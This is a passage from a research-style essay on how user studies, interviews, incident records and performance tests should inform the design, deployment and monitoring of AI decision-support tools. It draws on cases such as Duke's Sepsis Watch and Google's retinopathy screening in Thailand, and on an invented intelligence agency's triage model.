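If explanations are hard to verify, hospitals might do better to require only proof that a model works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

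Opponents of the requirement point out that doctors already prescribe drugs, such as lithium, without fully understanding how they work. Careful trials show that the drugs help, and similar trials could justify using a model. Critics reply that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs, because a model may fail at another hospital in the same city if the data differ. Blackman and Veerapen answer that hospitals can detect this risk by comparing their patients with the training data, which requires developers to disclose how they built the model but not to explain each output.

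Supporters also argue that explanations help clinicians catch errors. The usual example is a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so using the model to decide who needed that care could have been disastrous. Opponents reply that the model correctly learned what happens under normal treatment, and that information about each patient's treatment would have solved the problem. That seems right, but someone had to notice the strange rule before anyone knew what information to add.

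Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that the best explainable model can't be better than the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true but not very useful to a hospital, which has to choose among the few models it can buy. As Rudin found, a simple model may predict just as well on the available data. Blackman and Veerapen argue more convincingly that clinicians often fail to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, so an explanation may protect them less than supporters expect. The experiments on explanations and acceptance are consistent with this.

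The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Blackman and Veerapen agree that there is a compelling case against opaque models that act autonomously, but they object to extending it to tools that a clinician uses alongside other evidence.

For such tools, measured performance seems the better basis for a decision when it is available. Hospitals usually find out what happened to a patient, but an intelligence agency may never learn whether a judgment was right, so it can't demand the same proof. Faithful explanations are more valuable there because analysts have little else to go on. Without known outcomes or faithful explanations, the agency has weak grounds for using the model for anything beyond suggesting what to read.

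### Faults that users find first

Performance figures can be wrong too, and users can often explain why. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. They observed 31 meetings and followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

All five tools came with impressive results, including a developer-reported AUC of 0.989 for one that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All five then did worse than the managers had expected in trials at their own hospital. "It takes half the scalp with it," said one manager, looking at what a tool had marked as a tumour on a brain scan.

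Because the managers knew the work, they could look for reasons that the summary figures had hidden:

- **Labels:** The experts who labelled mammograms for one tool had looked only at the current image. In practice, radiologists always compare it with earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice.
- **Missing context:** Another breast cancer tool based its output on two cropped ultrasound images and ignored clinical information that doctors consider essential.
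- **No agreed answer:** Radiologists disagreed about where a tumour ends or how old a bone looks, and sometimes no further test could settle it. A tool that matched one expert perfectly would still disagree with another.

This is good evidence for the value of users' knowledge, but the managers detected the poor performance through trials, not intuition. Before the trials, they had been impressed by the reported figures. They used their professional knowledge to suggest why the performance was poor.

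The trials also had weaknesses. Managers compared the bone-age tool with the average of two radiologists' opinions, and the mammogram tool mainly with one radiologist's. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results, which are usually better evidence of cancer. Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologist's, and one manager said that the tool and the radiologist had both often been wrong.

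The hospital continued with three of the tools that had disappointed it, including one that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue, because a false alarm there does little harm and a radiologist still reads every image. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less certain. Knowing the work helped the managers decide which errors they could accept, which they couldn't have done from an accuracy figure alone.

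Users may also know that a model will receive inputs it can't handle. One paper quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unusable. The staff who took them could probably have predicted this, but a test on clear images would not have revealed it.

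### Turning a suspicion into a test

A user's suspicion is much more useful when researchers can say what they would measure if it were true. For example, clinicians might suspect that the sepsis model flags only patients they already worry about. Researchers tested this idea by limiting the model to data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. Its accuracy was then no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model had apparently been relying on treatments and tests that reflected what doctors already suspected.

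Other suspicions can be translated in a similar way.

| What a user says | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| "It only tells me what I already know." | Accuracy using only data from before staff acted |
| "It misses things in phone calls." | Recall on phone calls compared with other reports |
| "Whoever labelled this didn't know the job." | How often two experts, working separately, agree with each other and with the labels |
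| "Our pictures are too dark for it." | The share of local images that the model can't process |

Suppose several analysts at the invented agency make the second complaint. The researchers collect 200 important reports from before the trial, when analysts still read everything. Half are shipping records and half are transcribed phone calls. Important reports found during the trial would mostly be ones the model had flagged, so using them would hide the misses the researchers are looking for.

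Before running the model, the researchers agree with the director that a gap of 10 points or more would be serious. The model flags 88 of the 100 shipping records but 64 of the 100 phone calls. The gap is 24 points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 35, so the analysts were right.

The analysts also think the gap arises because the transcription software misspells foreign names. The researchers correct the names in all 100 phone calls, change nothing else, and run the model again. If it now flags 83, the misspellings explain most of the gap. If it still flags about 64, the failure the analysts noticed has another cause, and correcting names would have wasted money.

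## Turning findings into design requirements

A complaint that the model misses things in phone calls is easy to act on because it is either true or false. Many interview findings are harder to use. If researchers report that "analysts want to see what the model missed", developers could add a screen, issue a monthly error report or do nothing. General principles are also hard to act on. Dorton and Stanley ask what a software team would do differently if someone told it to make its AI "fair and governable". They based ELATE, their list of questions for developers, on real incidents in which people had gained or lost trust.

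### From an incident to a question

Dorton and Stanley's eight interviews produced 24 items for the list. Another 34 came from 29 cases in earlier publications that used nearly the same interview method. The remaining 43 came from 30 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. For each incident, the researchers asked what had affected trust, what had contributed to it, whether developers could have done anything about it, and which questions might have prompted them to. They then took five steps, which are easiest to follow through one item:

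1. They identified the factor that had affected trust and gave it a short title. A user's complaint that a new version of a tool no longer showed the raw data became "Raw Data Inspection".
2. They drafted at least two questions, usually one about the user and one about the system. Which raw inputs might users rely on to check or interpret outputs? How could the system make these available when needed but hide them otherwise?
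3. They removed duplicates, and merged items if the questions had similar wording or would probably get similar answers.
4. They grouped the items into areas and defined each area. If an item didn't fit the definition, they moved the item or changed the definition. Raw Data Inspection went under "Presenting and Exploring Outputs".
5. They checked that all items followed the same format, with a title, questions and a real example.

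This reduced 101 items to 53 in eight areas, which range from user requirements to maintenance after release.

The finished item in MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024) adds that the developers eventually put the raw data back so that users could check the AI as they worked. It also includes a second incident, in which users who had lost trust in a tool began checking every line of input before running it, which took a lot of work. Both incidents appear under one title, but the first group wanted to see the data, while the second might have been better off with cleaner data that they didn't have to read. A team that read only the title could easily build the wrong feature.

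Dorton and Stanley regard the large number of duplicates as a sign of relative saturation. This is weak evidence because merging items generously also produces many duplicates, and more than half of the items came from very similar interviews. Their coding wasn't independent and doesn't show how common each factor is, so developers can't use the list to decide which problem matters most.

Dorton and Stanley suggest that developers and users discuss one area of their list of questions in a session of 30 to 60 minutes at the start or end of each sprint, a short cycle of development work. Participants read the questions aloud, agree on answers, and write down how they will know that they have dealt with each issue. Dorton and Stanley call this procedure "notional" and say it needs more research. They also warn that developers can dismiss a question as irrelevant or answer it superficially, and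 that the list includes no guidance on what to do about the answers.

MITRE encourages teams to think by analogy before dismissing an item. For example, the item on access control is based on a case in which a video service showed disturbing content to toddlers. A tool that predicts when equipment needs maintenance could have a similar problem if it combined many unclassified records into a classified output and showed it to people without clearance. Its developers might miss this risk if they considered only the original case.

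One safeguard would be to let developers skip a question only if a user agrees it is irrelevant. Another, which Dorton and Stanley suggest for future work, is to have developers and users answer separately, then compare and revise their answers until they agree. This would show where developers had misjudged users and let a junior analyst answer before hearing what a senior developer thinks.

### From a question to a requirement and a test

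McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) describe two formats for writing up what users need in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. A user story records who wants something, what they want and why. A requirement specifies what the system "shall" do, precisely enough for someone to evaluate it. They also advise keeping the context of each quotation. For example, "I want the ability to annotate equipment status" is unclear until the reader learns that the speaker wanted to mark faulty equipment as unavailable when the system had no record of the fault.

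ELATE doesn't include a requirement or an acceptance test for raw data. The last four rows of this table are invented and extend ELATE's method to the agency's model.

| Stage | The raw-data item |
|---|---|
| **What the user said** | They could no longer see the small signals that showed where the AI was missing something |
| **ELATE's questions** | Which raw inputs do users rely on? How can the system show them only when needed? |
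| **User story** | As an analyst, I want to see the reports that the model didn't flag, so that I can notice what it missed |
| **Requirement** | The system shall list every report the model has read, flagged or not, and shall open the full original text within two seconds of a click |
| **Test of the function** | Open 300 reports chosen at random; every one opens in time and matches the archive |
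| **Test of the purpose** | Analysts who can open the original text find at least half of the missed reports in a set of old reports |

If all 300 reports pass the function test, the failure rate is probably below 1%. A system could pass this test and still be useless to analysts, so the agency also has to test whether the feature serves its purpose.

For the purpose test, 12 analysts each receive two lists of 50 old reports that the model didn't flag. Five reports in each list mattered. Analysts can open the original text for one list but see only headlines and sources for the other, and the researchers vary which list comes with the text. Before the test, the agency decides that analysts with the text must together find at least 30 of the 60 reports that mattered, and at least 15 more than they find without it. They must also select no more than 10% of the 540 unimportant reports, or they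 could pass by selecting everything.

Suppose the analysts find 33 missed reports with the text and 12 without it, and wrongly select 40 unimportant reports with the text. The feature would pass the test and give analysts the chance to notice what the model missed, as the user story requires, but it wouldn't give them the time to do so. The model leaves 920 reports unflagged each day, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need 7 hours and 40 minutes.

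The agency could also require the system to list first the 40 unflagged reports that came closest to being flagged, which would take 20 minutes to read. This would help only if missed reports tend to score just below the model's threshold. Developers can check this on old reports before they build anything. If many missed reports have very low scores, the list would give analysts false reassurance.

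### Starting from professional standards

Developers can also work in the other direction, from general standards to features. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned nine standards for US intelligence analysts' work into a scorecard for AI systems, known as MAST. The standards include describing sources, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and being relevant to the customer.

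*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a design process based on MAST. The design team first talks to people who will use or be affected by the system, then decides which tasks the system should do and sets a target rating for each MAST standard. The team devises features to reach those ratings and combines them into mock-ups. People outside the team rate the mock-ups and, later, working prototypes. If the ratings or the system's functions fall short, the team goes back to an earlier step.

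Cohen and colleagues used this process to build READIT, a tool that summarises text for intelligence analysts. They designed two versions of the first READIT, which was meant for monitoring social media. The full version aimed for "excellent" on every standard and the plain version only for "fair". In an online study, 43 people each watched a presentation of one version, and those who saw the full version rated it higher on eight of the nine standards. But the high ratings did not reveal two problems. The team had no suitable data, and pilot participants and others involved in the project strongly suggested that the tool wouldn't work as a credible prototype for real analysts.

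The team redesigned READIT to help analysts search thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of terrorist activity, with summaries written by a deep-learning model. The full version added groups of related topics, more interactive charts, information about how the system worked, and the original report behind each summary.

Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security to one of the two versions. Analysts with the full version again gave higher average ratings on eight standards. On a questionnaire about trust in the system's performance, process and purpose, they scored significantly higher only on purpose. They also took ten minutes longer on average to finish the task.

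*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) also compares the two versions of READIT. People found the full version more credible and less risky, but they didn't perform significantly better with it. Average performance was higher with the plain version, though this may be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues accept that higher trust or MAST ratings don't necessarily mean better performance.

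The ratings are also partly circular, because the team designed the full version to meet the nine standards and then asked people how well it met them. The exception in both rounds, customer relevance, is more revealing. This standard depends most on knowing what particular users need, so interviews could add most there, although two small studies are weak evidence for this.

Both approaches led to showing users the original data, but for different reasons. MAST's sourcing standard concerns where information comes from, and READIT meets it by linking each summary to a report. The agency could also link each flag to its report, but analysts still wouldn't see the 920 unflagged reports. The user in ELATE complained about what the AI had missed, and a developer who started only from the sourcing standard might never think of that.

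### How findings get lost

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 industry practitioners from 20 companies. They distinguish people who build models, people who check them (such as subject experts, product managers and auditors), and people who use them. Their interviews suggest several ways that knowledge about users' needs fails to reach the people who could act on it.

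Some practitioners described a "curse of knowledge", in which builders struggled to work out what colleagues didn't know. Scheduling problems sometimes prevented meetings with users, and at least one practitioner regretted missing these discussions. Nobody mentioned having a tool that let experts give feedback without a meeting.

One discussion may not be enough. A healthcare data scientist needed several to learn what to show doctors, who always looked at the same five things. A ranked list of 200 inputs would have been of little use to them.

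Knowledge can also be lost when one team hands a model to another. One practitioner asked a data scientist to check a model's settings before integrating it with other software, and was told to reuse the previous ones. When something later went wrong, it was hard to tell whether the fault was in the model or the software around it.

The raw-data finding could get lost in a similar way. Suppose a researcher at the agency writes, "Analysts need the original reports to notice what the model missed." A manager shortens this to "Show source data" for a planning meeting. A developer then adds a link from each flag to its report and marks the task complete. Nobody has been careless, but analysts still can't see what the model missed because the links lead only to reports it flagged.

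This mistake would be easier to notice if the agency kept the quotation, reason and acceptance test with the requirement. The agency should also name an analyst who must agree that the requirement has been met, since the developer and manager may both believe it has when it hasn't.

Hong and colleagues interviewed mostly data scientists and only one user-experience researcher. Their study is therefore better evidence of how model builders struggle to learn from others than of mistakes researchers make, such as delivering a long report after the developers have finished.

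### Requirements from incident records

Interviews reveal problems that users noticed and are willing to discuss. Incident records can add failures that harmed other people or happened in organisations the researchers can't visit.

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, examined 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to identify the tasks involved and the traits each system had shown, such as being fast or explainable. They then compared those traits with the ones that workers familiar with the tasks said they would prefer. They concluded that a mismatch had contributed to the harm in 179 incidents (84%). The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. In human resources, workers often wanted an explainable system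 but got a fast one.

The 84% is weak evidence about causes. The language model had to judge from news reports whether an incident would still have happened with a system that had the preferred trait. When a system has made a mistake, calling it "basic" rather than "precise" may also mean little more than that it made one. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prove causation and that the database over-represents newsworthy harm.

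They also say that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, although their own counts (293 of 378) give 78%. Both figures are based on the preferences of 193 surveyed developers, not on evidence of what the people who built these systems intended, so the agency shouldn't use either to blame its developers.

Individual incidents are more useful than the percentages. In one, an AI tool used by a legal team in South Africa invented court cases that ended up in an urgent filing. If the agency later adds written summaries to its model, it could require every source in a summary to link to a report in the archive. Developers can test this automatically, but someone must also read a sample of the reports, because a real report may not support the claim that cites it.

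In another incident, staff couldn't turn off an automated system that was making decisions about field deployments, even though it was raising false alarms. The agency could require that a supervisor be able to turn off the flags and restore the ordinary list of reports within one minute. It could test this by having a supervisor who didn't help build the system do it on a busy morning.

ELATE drew on the same database, so a problem that appears in both sources may come from a single incident. The agency should read the original records before treating the two reports as independent confirmation.

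### Choosing between requests

Users' requests can conflict, and developers rarely have time for all of them. McDermott and colleagues suggest that a team could start with the topics that have the most codes or the greatest likely effect. Likely effect is the better guide, because a serious problem may come up only once.

How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If analysts disagree about whether the original text should stay on screen, developers can make it optional. If they disagree about whether the model is worse on phone calls, researchers should test it instead of holding a vote. Hong and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who spoke of clients' "superstitions", beliefs about the data that turned out to be false, but they also point out that it isn't always obvious whether the person or the model is right. If analysts disagree about whether missed reports are worse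 than false alarms, the director has to decide, because testing can't settle that question.

Some requests would increase trust without making the model any better. One person quoted in ELATE said that what would increase their trust was "not even the algorithm, but the user interface", which they thought should look sleek. Other requests serve the interests of the person asking. Hong and colleagues describe bank representatives who wanted explanations that would help them turn rejected loans into approved ones. Such explanations might please the representatives but lead to worse loans.

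But the agency shouldn't automatically reject a request because it would only increase trust. If analysts are ignoring correct flags, a more attractive screen might lead them to accept more of these, along with more wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to overlook an important report than to accept a false alarm. If it is *w* times as bad, the agency can score each request as follows:

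score = *w* × (extra important reports found) − (extra false alarms accepted)

Suppose the agency tries simple prototypes of three features on old reports and estimates their daily effects.

| Request | Analysts who asked, of 14 | Extra important reports found | Extra false alarms accepted | Score if *w* = 3 | Score if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sleeker screen** | 9 | 2 | 8 | −2 | 12 |
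| **Original text of unflagged reports** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| **Warning on flags from phone calls** | 2 | −1 | −6 | 3 | −4 |

The warning makes analysts reject six more false alarms a day but also one more important report. It ranks first if overlooking an important report is three times as bad as a false alarm (*w* = 3), and last if overlooking one is ten times as bad (*w* = 10). The sleeker screen ranks last at three and first at ten. The original text never ranks first, but it is the only feature with a positive score in both cases, so it is the safest choice if the director is unsure about *w*. The director should set *w*, or a range for it, before seeing the scores. Otherwise, anyone with a favourite feature can argue for the value that puts it first.

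## Using user studies in the decision to deploy

Once the developers have built the worthwhile features, the director still has to decide what to do with the model. The director should judge the model's performance separately from the analysts' reliance on it, because problems with each need different remedies.

| | Users rely on it well | Users rely on it badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance is adequate** | Release it, for the tasks and users tested | Run it silently while retraining users or redesigning the screen or workflow, then test reliance again |
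| **Performance is inadequate** | Restrict it to triage if it passes a test for that job; otherwise hold it back | Hold it back and redesign the model |

Triage here means using the outputs only to decide what people look at first. In a silent run, the model processes live cases, but the people doing the work don't see its outputs. A silent run is also the right choice when nobody has measured performance on live data yet. It can't show how users rely on the outputs, because they never see them.

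The director should set numerical thresholds for "adequate" and "well" before seeing any results. A behavioural test can measure reliance, for example as the share of wrong outputs that analysts accept. Interviews are most useful in the top right cell, where they help the director choose a remedy. Training may be enough if analysts accept errors because they misunderstand a label, but it will achieve very little if they understand the label and have no time to open the original report.

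### Why good interviews can't rescue a failed test

Committees often combine different kinds of evidence into one score. Suppose a model gets 4 out of 10 for performance and 9 out of 10 for user trust. The average is 6.5, which might be enough to pass. But users' trust does nothing to correct the model's errors, and it can increase the number that people act on:

errors acted on = outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted

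If 40 of 100 outputs are wrong and users accept 45% of those, they act on 18 errors. If they trust the model more and accept 90%, they act on 36. Interviews that show more trust may therefore accompany worse outcomes, so the model has to pass the accuracy test and the user study separately.

Skilled users can sometimes get good results from a weak model if they know when to ignore it. But the agency has to use old cases to test whether its analysts can do this, rather than rely on the analysts' own belief that they can.

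Unfavourable interviews are different. They can reasonably delay a model that has passed its test until researchers have tested the complaint.

### The invented agency's decision

Suppose the director sets standards for two possible uses. If the model is used as a filter, where analysts read only the reports it flags, it must flag at least 95% of the important ones. If it is used for triage, where analysts read the flagged reports first and still read the rest, important reports must on average appear in the first quarter of the list. Analysts must also find as many important reports by the end of the day as they did before using the model.

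The model misses too many important reports to work as a filter. It catches 80% of them, and even the top of the 95% interval is 89%. It would still fail if 12 of the 14 participants in the user study had asked for the filter immediately.

It does better at triage. In a list of 1,000 reports in random order, the average important report is about 500th. With flagged reports first, the 16 that the model catches are at position 40.5 on average, and the 4 it misses are at position 540.5. The overall average is

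(16 × 40.5 + 4 × 540.5) / 20 ≈ 141

This meets the first standard for triage. Whether the model meets the second depends on the analysts. Suppose the trial's logs show that they open 98% of unflagged reports on ordinary days but 35% on busy ones. Before the trial they read every report, even if they had to stay late. On a busy day they now miss about 2.6 of the 4 important unflagged reports (65% of 4), so they are using a triage tool as a filter.

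That puts the agency in the top right cell. Suppose analysts explain in interviews that supervisors treat the day's work as finished once the flagged reports are done. Training the analysts wouldn't change this, so the director changes the rule to keep each list open until someone has read the unflagged reports. On busy mornings, one analyst reads only those reports. Analysts must also open the original before using a flagged report, because they accepted 45% of wrong outputs in the 200-case exercise.

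Before going further, the director tries the new rule with one team on old reports, under the deadlines of a busy day. If the team finds as many important reports with the model as without it, the team can use the model for triage. Everyone else continues as before while the model runs without showing them its output.

The silent run also gives the agency a much better estimate of recall. The other teams read every report without seeing the flags, so the agency can check the model's flags against their decisions. In 60 working days, these teams should find about 1,200 important reports. If the model flags 80% of them, the 95% interval for recall is about 78% to 82%. The estimate will be too high if analysts tend to miss the same reports as the model.

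### Eye screening in Thailand

A model can pass a performance test and still cause trouble in the workplace, as Google found with a deep-learning system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to examine a photograph of their eyes. The system could produce a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

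*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observation and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, while a separate study measured the system's performance.

Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had sensibly designed it to refuse unclear images, since a guess could miss disease. But after a refusal, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Refusals frustrated nurses when they thought the eyes looked healthy, and some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that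 patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure can leave out the patients whose images a system does not grade. Suppose a system grades the images of 79 out of 100 patients and gets 75 right. It is 95% accurate on the images it grades, but a quarter of the patients go home without a correct result.

The fieldwork led the researchers to change the study's protocol. Instead of sending every patient with an unreadable image to an ophthalmologist, they had eye specialists review the image and the patient's medical records first. Beede says this helped avoid unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

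In the performance study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened patients' sight, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. The two were almost equally good at recognising patients without such disease. In all, 31.5% of patients received a referral, but that figure combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many journeys the new protocol prevented.

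Neither study could have replaced the other, because nurses couldn't have known that the system would detect more disease than the specialists, and the detection rate doesn't show that a clinic's queue can start at 6 a.m. Google Research says that it and its partners have since used the model for more than one million screenings. This shows the system has spread, but not how well the clinics use it.

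### Sepsis Watch at Duke

A warning system at Duke University Hospital produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for certain patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). The researchers helped to develop and evaluate the system's successor, Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis for patients in the emergency department.

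The Sepsis Watch team changed who receives the alerts. Specialist nurses monitor the scores on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about high-risk patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat them. At the threshold the team chose, only 20% of high-risk alerts were correct, the same precision as the invented agency's model. Doctors can tolerate the false alarms more easily when they come as a call from a nurse who has looked at the patient's chart than as another pop-up.

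*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team ran its model silently for three months before the launch in November 2018. During that time, the team corrected mismatches in the live data and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check the threshold. They were also told to contact a patient's doctors if they saw someone who needed immediate help, and any silent run in a hospital should include this instruction.

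Qualitative research began well before the launch. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. By the time of the 2019 paper, an independently funded anthropologist had completed 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The observations showed that nurses had started reading each patient's full record before phoning, a step nobody had designed. They also suggested that staff had trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later.

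For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) then interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting about four months after the launch. The nurses generally thought the model was accurate. The doctors trusted it less, and several found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new from them. Four of the 15 participants had helped to develop the programme, so the praise deserves some caution.

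As a result of the interviews, nurses no longer had to phone a doctor who had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, they got more space for written comments, and the screen showed graphs of each patient's risk over time less prominently. The rollout report by Sendak and colleagues describes an earlier change, also prompted by staff feedback. Nurses began phoning the patient's own bedside nurse about outstanding treatment, so that the message no longer depended on a charge nurse passing it on.

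The interviews also revealed a delay that a test of the model alone would have missed. The model was useful within a patient's first hour in the department, but nurses sometimes waited for more information before they felt confident enough to call, which partly defeats the purpose of an early warning. But the extra information probably also helped them avoid some false alarms, so the hospital would need to measure both effects before telling nurses to call sooner.

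The team chose not to explain individual scores, partly because the recommended treatment is much the same whatever causes the sepsis. It tried to earn trust in other ways, including testing the model on local data and describing its limits in a one-page document. As a result, nurses had to do some of the explaining. One nurse, quoted in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients*, had no good answer when doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did "repair work" and point out that organisations often overlook it.

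This matters when another hospital wants to use the model. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, describes a later test on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments at Summa Health, another health system. Such a test can show whether the model's predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether the new hospital has nurses with time to read charts and make calls. Without them, staff might ignore the model's alerts as they do others.

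The published evidence from Duke is much better on how staff used the model than on whether patients benefited. The rollout report gives only pre-launch figures: 51% of sepsis patients received all three measured parts of their early care within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Duke extended the programme to two community hospitals in June 2019, before the report appeared. A clinical trial was to provide the results, and its registry entry, Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists it as completed.

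Another sepsis system, TREWS, has evidence on both questions. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts instead of dismissing them automatically, and its researchers reported an 18% reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. The lead researcher founded the company that develops TREWS, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

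### When a finding leads to no change

Clear cases of an organisation ignoring a user study are hard to find, since the organisation would have to publish both the study and its failure to act on it. Individual findings can still go unaddressed. One Duke doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the model's alerts partly reflected the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Researchers found the same problem to be a serious weakness of the Epic sepsis model.

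The complaint is plausible, because Sepsis Watch's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Duke's researchers had found that these inputs improved performance, but a model that learns from doctors' suspicions can score better on past records while giving doctors less new information. Sandhu and colleagues list changes to the screen and the workflow but no test of this complaint. The change to the calling rule would make redundant calls less annoying, but it would not show how many patients the model had identified before doctors suspected sepsis. The hospital could measure this with the test that researchers used on the Epic model.

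A more serious failure is having no way to act on what users know, as in the workplace where staff couldn't turn off a system despite its false alarms.

### What the rules require

Laws and guidelines increasingly require or encourage organisations to consider the people who use AI, but leave much of the method unspecified. The table covers the EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), memorandum M-25-21 (2025) from the US Office of Management and Budget, and DECIDE-AI (2022), a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI.

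| Text | What it requires | What it recommends or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 14**, for providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of over-reliance, override outputs and stop the system | How to show that overseers actually catch errors |
| **AI Act, Article 26**, for organisations that use these systems | Competent, trained overseers with authority; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months; suspending use and reporting if the system presents a risk | Whether to interview or observe users |
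| **FDA guidance**, for makers of medical devices | Nothing by itself, though binding regulations require makers to validate a device's design against users' needs | Tests with at least 15 people from each user group, in realistic conditions, followed by questions about any errors |
| **M-25-21**, for federal agencies using high-impact AI | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training and human oversight; stopping uses that don't comply, unless they have a waiver | How to collect and use feedback from end users |
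| **DECIDE-AI**, for researchers | Nothing in law | Reporting how the researchers studied human factors, when and why users departed from the outputs, and what errors occurred |

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage of patients, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

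None of these texts requires interviews for every system. The FDA guidance comes closest to describing a user study, because it recommends watching people perform critical tasks and then asking them about mistakes and near misses. A test with fifteen participants is enough to find common problems but, like interviews, it can miss a problem that affects a tenth of users.

Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. The physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT could have rejected it, but many evidently didn't. A provider could therefore build an override button, explain over-reliance in the manual and still sell a system whose errors users usually accept. A buyer should ask how many wrong outputs users rejected in a test.

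The AI Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The invented agency might not have to follow either, so any duties it took on from them could be voluntary. The Duke team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

These distinctions depend partly on what an organisation says a system is for. M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If staff stop reading a triage list halfway down, the tool that ordered it determines which items they never see, even though a manager could argue that it only changes the order. Regulators and directors should check the logs of how staff use the tool before accepting the organisation's description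 of it.

### Monitoring after release

The evidence for releasing a model starts to go out of date immediately, because the inputs and the users' habits change. At Duke, a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators received weekly figures on how many patients the system flagged, how long they stayed on the first list, and how many received each part of their treatment on time. The developers separately tracked the model's inputs and outputs. They needed both records because a change in treatment times could come from the model, the staff or the patients.

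The invented agency can attach a limit to each signal before release.

| What to log | What a change could mean | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Important reports found in a random sample of unflagged ones | The model is missing more | 17 or more in 2,300 reports |
| Share of unflagged reports that analysts open on busy days | Analysts are using the model as a filter | Below 90% in any week |
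| Share of accepted flags for which analysts didn't open the original | Analysts are checking less | Above 10% in any month |
| Reports by source, language and length | The model is reading material that nobody tested it on | A new source supplies more than 5% of reports |
| Wrong outputs that reach an official | The safeguards have failed | One serious case |

The first limit is 17 important reports found in a repeat of the 23-day check of unflagged reports. If the model still misses four important reports a day, the check should find about 10. Chance alone would produce 17 or more in about 3% of such periods, or roughly once in three years. If the model began to miss eight a day, the check would reach the limit about 78% of the time. A lower limit would catch more real declines but cause more false alarms.

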